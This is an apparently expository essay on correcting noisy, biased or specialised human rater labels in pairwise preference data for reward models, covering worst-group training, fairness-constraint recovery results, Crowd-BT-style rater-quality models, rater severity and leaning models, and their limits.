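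Ahnert and colleagues then used 250,249 real comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the older of two people in photographs. The workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. The researchers corrected the recorded ages and kept 2,403 women and 2,403 men with matching ages. Sampling more women did not correct their under-representation at the top of the age ranking. Fairness-Aware PageRank was less accurate than the methods that ignored gender. The researchers attribute this partly to the bias being weaker than in their simulation.

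*Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that sampling more women partly worked, but the men in those data were older on average. The 2026 version reverses this finding, although a figure caption still repeats it. The later result deserves more trust because it separates the workers' bias from a real difference in age.

### Training for the worst-served category

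Worst-group optimisation adjusts each group's weight during training. In a well-known version, Group-DRO, each training step uses the group with the highest loss, so training continues on that group until another has a higher loss. This is sensible if medicine has the highest loss because the model has seen too few medical pairs.

With a flip rate of 0.30, even a perfect model matches only 70% of the medical labels. If the code labels are clean and the model orders more than 70% of code pairs correctly, it will score lower on medicine than on code even if it orders every medical pair correctly.

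The effect is stronger with the logarithmic loss that developers normally use to train reward models, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. On the medical labels, the average loss cannot fall below −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives every output an even chance. On clean code labels, a model has the same loss of 0.61 if it gives the better program only a 54% chance. Until the model becomes that uncertain about code, every training step uses medical pairs.

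Piratla and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. They trained a simple classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Group-DRO is meant to protect groups like the small one, but it trained only on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method, which at each step favours the group whose examples most reduce the loss across all groups.

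All three groups followed the same rule, so the classifier still learned something about the clean groups from the noisy examples. A reward model would learn much less about code from medical pairs, so the harm could be greater.

One remedy is to minimise the largest regret instead of the largest loss. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that group. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) and *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) both take this approach. The second paper credits Agarwal and Zhang with noting that using regret stops training from favouring a group merely because its labels are noisy.

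Regret can also be measured as the shortfall from the highest achievable accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 on medicine has a measured accuracy of 0.66, only 0.04 below the ceiling of 0.70. If its accuracy on clean code labels is 0.86, it falls 0.14 short, so training rightly puts more weight on code. But noise also shrinks regret. If true accuracy on medicine were only 0.70, measured accuracy would be 0.58 and the shortfall 0.12. Training would still put more weight on code, even though the model was now much less accurate on medicine. Minimising regret can therefore underweight the noisy category, whereas Group-DRO overweights it.

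On photographs of celebrities, the method in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* achieved lower regret than Group-DRO when label noise differed between groups, but slightly higher regret without added noise.

Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proves that worst-group training can tolerate arbitrary label errors in the simple case of a model with a single artificial neuron. The algorithm's result is within a constant factor of the best possible neuron under the least favourable weighting of the groups. However, "best" is measured by loss on the faulty labels, so the noisiest group can still dominate.

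### Data errors that a fairness constraint can repair

Fairness constraints can improve accuracy when the data are biased against one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers a classifier that accepts or rejects people from two groups. The data on the larger group are accurate, but some people in the smaller group who deserve acceptance are missing from the data or wrongly labelled "reject".

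Suppose the best possible classifier would accept 90 loan applicants from the smaller group, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would default. If two thirds of the good payers are missing from the data, 20 good payers and 30 defaulters remain. A program that minimises errors on these data, and has no other way to distinguish these applicants, will reject them all.

Equal opportunity can prevent this. If the program rejects every good payer in the smaller group, it must also reject every good payer in the larger group, which causes many errors on accurate data. The best classifier satisfies the constraint because its measured true positive rate is the same as its real one. The good payers who remain in the data are a random selection of all good payers, and nobody has wrongly labelled a defaulter as a good payer.

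Blum and Stangl prove that training with this constraint recovers the best classifier if several assumptions hold. Both groups must have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who deserve acceptance. The best classifier must also be wrong equally often in both groups, with its errors spread evenly. If the only problem is wrong "reject" labels, recovery further requires

(1 − 2η) − 2rν(1 − η) > 0

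Here η is the best classifier's error rate, r is the smaller group's share of the population, and ν is the share of the smaller group's deserving members who have a wrong label. If the best classifier errs 20% of the time and the smaller group is a quarter of the population, the left side stays positive even when nearly all of that group's deserving members are mislabelled. If the error rate is 30%, the two groups are equal in size and ν is 90%, the left side is negative and the constrained program rejects everyone.

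More generally, recovery works for any mixture of missing and mislabelled people that doesn't remove a whole class, if the smaller group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third. It also works if the smaller group is at most a third of the population and η is below one quarter. The proof assumes unlimited data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting, and extend the recovery result to error rates that vary from person to person.

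Blum and Stangl also examined other remedies.

| Remedy | Deserving people missing | Deserving people labelled "reject" | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, within bounds | Recovers, within bounds | Recovers, within bounds |
| Equalised odds | Recovers, within bounds | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails, according to Blum and Stangl | Fails |

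Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong because it also compares false positive rates. Suppose half of each group deserves acceptance, the best classifier makes no mistakes, and 30% of the smaller group's deserving members are wrongly labelled "reject". The classifier correctly accepts these members, but they count as false positives under the wrong labels. Its measured false positive rate is therefore 23% in the smaller group and zero in the larger one, where the labels are correct, so the classifier violates equalised odds.

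Reweighting here raises the weight of only the smaller group's accepted members, not the whole category, until the group's ratio of acceptances to rejections matches the larger group's. In the same example, 35 of every 100 labels in the smaller group are acceptances, so each acceptance gets a weight of 65/35 = 1.86. This corrects for unreliable labels because, when the base rates are equal and all the errors go one way, the shortfall in acceptances shows how many labels are wrong.

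Reweighting can fail when two distortions cancel out in the overall acceptance rate. For example, suppose a group has 100 deserving and 300 undeserving members, but half the deserving members are wrongly labelled "reject" and two thirds of the undeserving members are missing from the data. Of the 200 people who remain, 50 are labelled "accept". That is a quarter, the same as the true share of deserving members, so reweighting changes nothing. But the labels of the 100 deserving members are evenly split, so training on them does not teach a model to accept those members.

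Blum and Stangl seem too pessimistic about demographic parity. Leaving people out of the data changes the share of a group that the best classifier accepts, so that classifier can violate parity on the faulty data. Wrong labels alone do not change that share. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which parity also recovers the best classifier. When wrong labels are the only fault, their requirement reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Parity still depends on equal base rates, which the code and medicine example lacks.

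### Whether specialists' mistakes fit

Rater specialisation usually produces errors in both directions. When a programmer compares two recipes in random order, each flipped label takes a win from one recipe and gives it to the other, so the errors can't be one-sided. Because some outputs labelled as winners are really losers, the measured true positive rate mixes in false positives, as Sharma and Deshpande also show. Blum and Stangl's argument then no longer applies, and an equal-accuracy constraint can do the harm described for code and recipes.

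Raters who systematically undervalue an unfamiliar category come closer to Blum and Stangl's model, in which labels err in only one direction. Suppose raters compare AI answers with human-written ones, and those who cannot judge a medical answer choose the human's. If they never err the other way, some of the AI's medical wins are recorded as losses, but none of its losses are recorded as wins. Equal opportunity could correct this error, but only if the AI beats the human as often on medicine as on code. The theorem would not apply to the earlier example, even if every error went one way, because X beats Y on 80% of code pairs and 20% of medical pairs.

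Undervaluing also affects direct comparisons between categories, but equal opportunity does not correct it there. Equal opportunity works in Blum and Stangl's model because it uses only the "accept" labels, all of which are correct. Equalising the measured accuracies in both directions would also use the labels that wrongly prefer the overvalued category, and would therefore favour that category, as with the sports and cooking videos.

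### Testing the recovery result

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built software that adds a known error to training data, applies a fairness method, and compares the result with the original data. They used it to test Blum and Stangl's result for missing people under an equalised odds constraint. One fifth of the simulated population belonged to the minority group, and the best classifier disagreed with 40% of the labels, a high but permissible rate.

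With 300 training examples, the constrained classifier made the same decision as the best classifier in 84% of cases, averaged over different amounts of missing data. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained classifier still came closer to the best one when at most 20% of the minority's positive examples were missing. The model had only seven parameters, so larger models may need more data, although less noisy labels would make the task easier.

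The constraint also could not replace information that was missing altogether. When the researchers randomly deleted 99% of the minority examples, agreement with the best classifier on that group fell to 69%, even though they started with 30,000 training examples. Unequal base rates lowered agreement more, to 42% when 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority were positive and 40% of the minority's positive examples were missing.

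Akpinar and colleagues then tested uneven two-sided noise, the kind closest to what specialised raters produce. They flipped 40% of the majority's labels and between 0% and 45% of the minority's. The further the minority's rate was from 40%, the less often the constrained classifier agreed with the best one on that group. Over most of this range, the minority had more accurate labels than the majority but still got worse decisions. If 10% of the minority's labels are wrong and half of each group is positive, the best classifier has a measured true positive rate of 90% in the minority and 60% in the majority. Because these rates differ, it violates the constraint, and collecting more labels of the same quality would not change that.

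## Correcting labels by modelling the raters

Reweighting, worst-group training and parity constraints all use the labels as given. A developer can instead estimate how often the raters are wrong and correct for it when combining their labels. This takes simple algebra if there is a single known flip rate, but many raters of unknown quality require a statistical model, whose assumptions determine how much weight each rater's votes get.

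### Undoing a known flip rate

Random flips distort a win rate in the same way as a model's measured accuracy, so the same correction applies. If e is the flip rate, then

true win rate = (measured win rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the code and medicine example, raters flipped 30% of the medical labels, and X's measured win rate on medicine was 38%. The correction gives (0.38 − 0.30)/0.40 = 20%, which is X's true rate.

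The corrected figure is less precise, because dividing by 0.4 multiplies the sampling error by 2.5 and the variance by 6.25. With 500 medical labels, the measured 38% is uncertain by about 4 points either way and the corrected 20% by about 11. At a flip rate of 0.45 the variance grows a hundredfold, so the correction can't produce a useful estimate from labels that are close to random. Like the correction for accuracy, it is sensitive to errors in e. A flip rate of 0.25 would give X 26%, and 0.40 would give −10%, an impossible value that shows something is wrong.

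A cheap way to estimate e is to show raters some pairs twice, but this reveals only their slips and not their consistent biases.

Three raters who judge the same pairs are enough to estimate each one's accuracy without an answer key. A rater's edge over chance is 1 − 2e, where e is their error rate, so it is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater. If two raters err independently, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their edges. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%. The products are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18, so A's edge is √(0.48 × 0.24 / 0.18) = 0.8. A's accuracy is therefore (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90, and the same method gives 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C.

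Estimating a rater's flip rate from pairs with known answers does not require assuming that raters err independently. However, establishing the answers is expensive, and 50 pairs estimate a flip rate of 0.30 only to within about 13 percentage points. These pairs may also be easier than ordinary ones, since answers are easiest to establish when the two outputs plainly differ in quality.

### A quality estimate for every rater

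When there are many systems and many raters, a developer can build the correction into the Bradley–Terry model. The idea goes back to Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013. It gives each rater a probability of agreeing with the true preference, and estimates these probabilities together with the items' scores. Aczel and colleagues use a slightly different formula. With probability q, a rater judges as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and otherwise tosses a coin:

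P(rater prefers A to B) = q × a/(a + b) + (1 − q) × ½

A coin toss is wrong half the time, so the formula is equivalent to flipping a share e = (1 − q)/2 of the labels. The quality q = 1 − 2e is then the edge over chance from the three-rater example. It can't fall below zero, so the worst possible rater guesses at random, and their votes carry no information. Crowd-BT also allows for raters who do worse than chance, and counts each of their votes as evidence for the other output.

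Neither the scores nor the qualities are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates each from the other in a loop:

1. Start with provisional scores and qualities.
2. For every vote, calculate the probability that it was a judgement and not a coin toss. If p is the current chance of the recorded result, this is qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2).
3. Update each rater's quality to the average of these probabilities over that rater's votes.
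4. Update the items' scores, using the same probabilities as weights on the votes.
5. Repeat until the scores settle.

Suppose the current scores give A an 80% chance of beating B. A vote for A from a rater with a quality of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.86, and a vote for B gets 0.62. For a rater with a quality of 0.2, the weights are 0.29 and 0.09. Raters who often vote for the lower-scored output therefore get a lower quality estimate, which reduces the weight of all their votes in the next round.

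The model also includes priors, which are assumptions that keep the estimates stable when there is little data. The prior on quality has the same effect as giving each rater ten extra votes, nine of them informed. For a rater whose 40 votes have weights that add up to 20, the prior raises the estimated quality from 20/40 = 0.50 to (20 + 9)/(40 + 10) = 0.58. Each round of the loop improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the loop may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

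Aczel and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including 4,074 comparisons of images from 28 compression models. Raters chose which of two images looked more like the original. Fifty raters had passed tests of their eyesight and screens, and another 62 were unscreened. The researchers redrew the raters at random 10,000 times and checked how often each method's top model matched the top model on the official CLIC challenge leaderboard. They also used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well each method's whole ranking matched the leaderboard.

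| Raters | Plain Bradley–Terry, with a prior | Crowd-BT | Aczel and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 | 75.3% (0.921) | 85.5% (0.921) | 99.3% (0.921) |
| 50 screened | 98.9% (0.921) | 97.2% (0.924) | 99.9% (0.920) |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% (0.837) | 32.4% (0.838) | 61.4% (0.843) |

Each cell gives the share of redraws with the right winner, with Kendall's τ in brackets. Modelling the raters made it much easier to find the best system but barely improved the ordering of the rest. Screening the raters helped more, as the plain model did better with the 50 screened raters than Aczel and colleagues' model did with the 62 unscreened ones.

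Even the rater-aware model's advantage in picking the best item depends on the prior on the items' scores, which was weak in the main comparison. Aczel and colleagues also tested a stronger prior, which pulls the scores closer together. With votes from all 112 raters, the plain model then picked the right winner at least 99.5% of the time, matching the rater-aware model, though the rest of its ranking became slightly less accurate. On a smaller image dataset, the same change reduced the rater-aware model's lead from over 20 points to between one and five. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from the plain model's weak prior rather than from correcting for unreliable raters.

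A poorly estimated rater parameter can also make results worse. On HUMAINE, a set of 105,220 chatbot comparisons, Crowd-BT identified the winner in 82.7% of redraws, compared with 97.4% for the plain model. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which offers rater-quality evaluation and paid for the image study, as the paper discloses.

The model estimates raters' relative quality more reliably than their absolute quality. If one system wins 62% of its comparisons with another, the raters may be perfect, or they may have a quality of 0.4 and perfect raters would have preferred that system 80% of the time. Results for more systems help to distinguish these cases, but the estimates still depend on the prior. If all raters judge medicine equally badly, the data contain little evidence that medical labels need correcting.

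### What one number leaves out

A single quality score for each rater averages over everything that rater judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point about related models that assign each rater one fixed number for reliability or expertise across all contexts.

Suppose two programmers are each right on 95% of code pairs and 70% of recipe pairs, while a cook is right on 70% of code pairs and 95% of recipe pairs. If they judge both subjects equally often, each has an average accuracy of 82.5%. The programmers prefer one recipe and the cook prefers the other. When raters err independently, the best weight for a vote is ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which on recipes is 2.9 for the cook and 0.85 for each programmer. The cook's vote should therefore decide the label, and it would be right in 78% of such cases. A model that estimates only one overall accuracy per rater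 would weight all three votes equally and choose the programmers' recipe, as a simple majority vote would.

The obvious fix, estimating a separate quality for every rater in every category, needs more labels than most datasets have. HUMAINE has 1,977 raters, who made about 53 comparisons each. With ten categories, the model would have to estimate nearly 20,000 qualities from about five comparisons each. Estimating a flip rate of 0.30 to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 labels, even when the right answers are known. Ten categories would therefore take 800 labels per rater, or about 1.6 million for the whole pool.

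Priors don't solve this, because with so few labels they determine the result. Suppose a rater has a true quality of 0.4 on recipes and has judged five of them. Even if the model correctly treats two of the five votes as informed, the prior above raises the estimate to (2 + 9)/(5 + 10) = 0.73.

A developer can manage with fewer labels per rater by using other raters' labels to help estimate each rater's behaviour. *PEBS* (2026) estimates how each rater's preferences are calibrated, then moves each estimate towards the average. The paper's reason for keeping separate estimates is that a reward model fitted to pooled labels suits an average rater who matches no real annotator. Moving estimates towards the average does the most harm to the estimate for a rare specialist, such as the one cook among many programmers. Grouping raters into a few types, as the worker–task models described earlier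 do, avoids some of this harm if there are enough cooks to form a type.

Estimating just two qualities for the entire pool, one for raters inside their field and one for raters outside it, may take even fewer resources. This method needs a reliable record of each rater's field and treats all specialists as equally good.

Estimating a separate quality for each rater in each category would still assume that this quality stays constant. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state shifts during annotation and systematically distorts the labels. If so, an average quality would be too low for some of a rater's votes and too high for others.

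### Correcting for harsh raters

Educational testing has long dealt with a different fault, examiners who mark too harshly or too generously. It uses item response theory, a family of models that separate the quality of a piece of work from the habits of whoever marked it. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied one of these models to scores that OpenAI collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, for four qualities, including coherence and factual accuracy, on seven-point scales.

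For each possible score, the model predicts the odds of that score against the one just below it:

log-odds = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold

Severity lowers all of a rater's scores. The model also estimates separate thresholds for each rater, which show how that rater uses the scale, including whether they avoid its ends, a habit called centrality. The model can estimate these effects only if the raters' work overlaps. If one group scores summaries that nobody else sees, low scores could mean either that the group is harsh or that the summaries are bad. The same problem arises with the lawyers and programmers who each judged only their own subject.

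Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. T5 came first among the language models in the raw averages. After correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the better of the two had been scored by severe raters, including the one who kept to the middle.

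Two problems weaken that conclusion. The researchers fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because a joint version did not work. Severity is relative, so each fit has its own zero point, and the researchers do not explain how they made the corrected scores comparable. A version without rater parameters also produced part of the change, moving one of the human-feedback models from third to second among the language models.

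It is also unclear from the design how much correcting for severity should have changed the results. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have marked every source down alike and the correction should have changed little. But 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is about ten per article, so many articles can't have had a full set, and harsh raters may have seen more of some sources than of others. The researchers call the results a proof of concept.

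Pairwise comparisons don't need correcting for severity, because a rater who marks both outputs down by the same amount still prefers the same one. But a rater's preference for one category, like the sports fan's, still affects pairs whose outputs come from different categories.

### Estimating each rater's leaning

A method called BARP, for bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons, estimates such leanings. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives every rater k a leaning θₖ, which the rater adds to each item from one of two groups:

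P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(sᵢ + θₖgᵢ − sⱼ − θₖgⱼ)

Here s is an item's true score, and g is 1 for a sports video and 0 for a cooking show. When both items belong to the same group, θₖ cancels. When they don't, a rater with a leaning of 1 picks the sports video over an equally good cooking show 73% of the time. The algorithm alternates between improving the scores and improving the leanings, holding the other fixed each time. With more than two groups, each rater needs one fewer leaning than there are groups.

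Ferrara tested BARP on 100 simulated items, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, with 50 raters who judged 100 pairs each. When the raters' leanings ranged from −5 to 5, the estimates were typically off by about half a unit. As the leanings grew stronger, BARP's ranking stayed about as accurate, while the rankings from the plain Bradley–Terry model, Crowd-BT and several other methods got worse.

The other methods failed in different ways. When strong biases in opposite directions balanced out, Crowd-BT classed some biased raters as adversaries who always answer the opposite of the truth. FA\*IR, which adjusts a finished ranking, found no significant imbalance between the groups and left the ranking unchanged, although individual raters were still misordering mixed pairs. The test favours BARP, though, because Ferrara generated the labels with the same formula that BARP fits.

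In this formula, adding a constant to every sports score and subtracting it from every rater's leaning leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The labels can therefore show that one rater favours sport more than another does, but not whether raters as a whole favour sport or sports videos are better. Ferrara acknowledges that these two explanations are hard to tell apart and assumes that the groups do not differ systematically in true quality. Statistical parity relies on a similar assumption. The assumption was true in the simulation because both groups' scores came from the same distribution.

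The assumption matters more on real data. Ferrara applied BARP to crowdworkers' judgements of which of two photographed people was older. The estimated biases clustered around zero, which Ferrara takes to mean that the workers had no clear bias on average. But that average can't be estimated from the labels, and Ahnert and colleagues did find a bias when they used the people's actual ages.

The differences between workers are better supported. Workers whom BARP estimated to be biased towards seeing men as older made more mistakes when the woman in a pair was older, and fewer when the man was. Their estimated bias had no visible relation to their mistakes on same-sex pairs. BARP had no access to the true ages, so this is an external check, although the biases and the mistakes both come from the same votes. Ferrara describes a bias of θ as seeing men as θ years older, but the formula measures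 θ in log-odds.

In another test, three measures of law students' performance took the place of raters: an admissions test, undergraduate grades and first-year grades. BARP estimated that all three were biased against non-white students, by 1.5, 0.7 and 1.8 respectively, and correcting for these biases brought white and non-white students closer together in the ranking. The data can show that undergraduate grades are less biased than the other two measures, but not how much of the gap common to all three comes from bias and how much from unequal schooling. The size of the correction therefore depends on the assumption that the groups are equal.

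A sample of mixed pairs with known answers would supply the missing constant, but BARP would still not model specialisation. Although it allows for raters who favour a category, it gives every rater the same random error in all categories, whereas a specialist's error is larger outside their field.

### Psychiatrists who disagree

Raters can also differ in how sharply they distinguish good options from bad ones. The model used for MENTAT, a set of questions about everyday decisions in psychiatry, allows for this. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight clinicians score five possible answers to each of 57 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions were about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) and record-keeping, and most had several defensible answers. The researchers turned the resulting 657 sets of scores into pairwise comparisons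 by noting which answer in each pair scored higher.

Their hierarchical Bradley–Terry model gives each clinician a slope and an offset:

P(clinician prefers i to j) = σ(offset + slope × (sᵢ − sⱼ))

If a clinician with a slope of 1 prefers one answer at odds of two to one, a clinician with a slope of 2 prefers it at four to one. In Aczel and colleagues' model, a rater with a quality of 0.4 is wrong at least 30% of the time, however obvious the better answer is. A rater with a low slope, by contrast, makes many mistakes on close pairs but few on easy ones, as someone outside their field does in the perceived-quality model. The slope would have to vary by subject to represent specialisation, but MENTAT gives each clinician only one.

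The offset is harder to justify. Lamparth and colleagues link the clinicians' differences to how strict or inclusive they are about acceptable answers, but strictness that applies equally to both answers in a pair cancels out when they are compared. In the formula, the offset favours whichever answer comes first. With an offset of 1, a clinician choosing between two equally good answers picks the first 73% of the time, regardless of which answer that is.

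The researchers compared the models' rankings with the answer that each question's writer had marked as best. The hierarchical model always ranked that answer in its top three, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked it last on at least one question. They concede that this test is not ideal. The writer's choice is one expert's opinion on a question designed to have several good answers, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean that a model better summarises the clinicians' views.

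Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between the clinicians were legitimate, and they limited the slopes and offsets so that the model removed only a little of the variation. One of the experts, rather than the model, identified answers that were plainly wrong, such as an incorrect billing code, and the researchers set the probabilities of those answers to zero by hand.

### When the majority is wrong

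All these models estimate a rater's reliability from agreement with other raters, so they can overestimate the reliability of raters who make the same mistakes. Suppose four programmers and a cook judge recipes. The programmers always pick the longer recipe, which is better 60% of the time, and the cook is right 95% of the time. The programmers agree with one another on every pair and with the cook on 59%. The three-rater calculation, applied to two programmers and the cook, gives the programmers an accuracy of 100% and the cook 59%. Labels based on these estimates are right 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the cook's own labels.

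Aczel and colleagues report that their estimates of rater quality correlate with how often raters agreed with the final ranking (0.55 for screened raters, 0.72 for unscreened ones). They present this as evidence that the model identifies reliable raters. But the model raises its estimate of a rater's quality when that rater's votes match its current scores, so it would produce such a correlation for the programmers too.

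A few pairs with known answers can expose the problem, even if there are too few to estimate flip rates precisely. On 20 such recipe pairs, the cook would get about 19 right and each programmer about 12. The pairs have to cover every category, because the same programmers would do well on code.

Known answers don't help when raters want different things. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives the brief answer a 60% chance of winning, which describes the raters correctly. Aczel and colleagues' model treats the preference of the 40% as noise because they always vote against the consensus. After 40 votes each, their quality falls to about 0.18, most of which comes from the prior, and the brief answer's chance of winning approaches 100%.

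Without enough votes from each person, the data can't show that there are two groups. If every rater votes once, a 60–40 split looks the same whether tastes are divided or everyone has the same weak preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a more general result by Qin and colleagues, who found that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise preferences.

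*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the question of whether a reward model should aim for an average of people's preferences, a separate result for each subgroup or person, or a compromise that works across them. If the aim is an average, the 60–40 split is correct and the near-unanimous one is an error. But if raters are judging which of two recipes will make a sauce that separates, the 40% may be wrong, in which case giving them less weight improves the labels.
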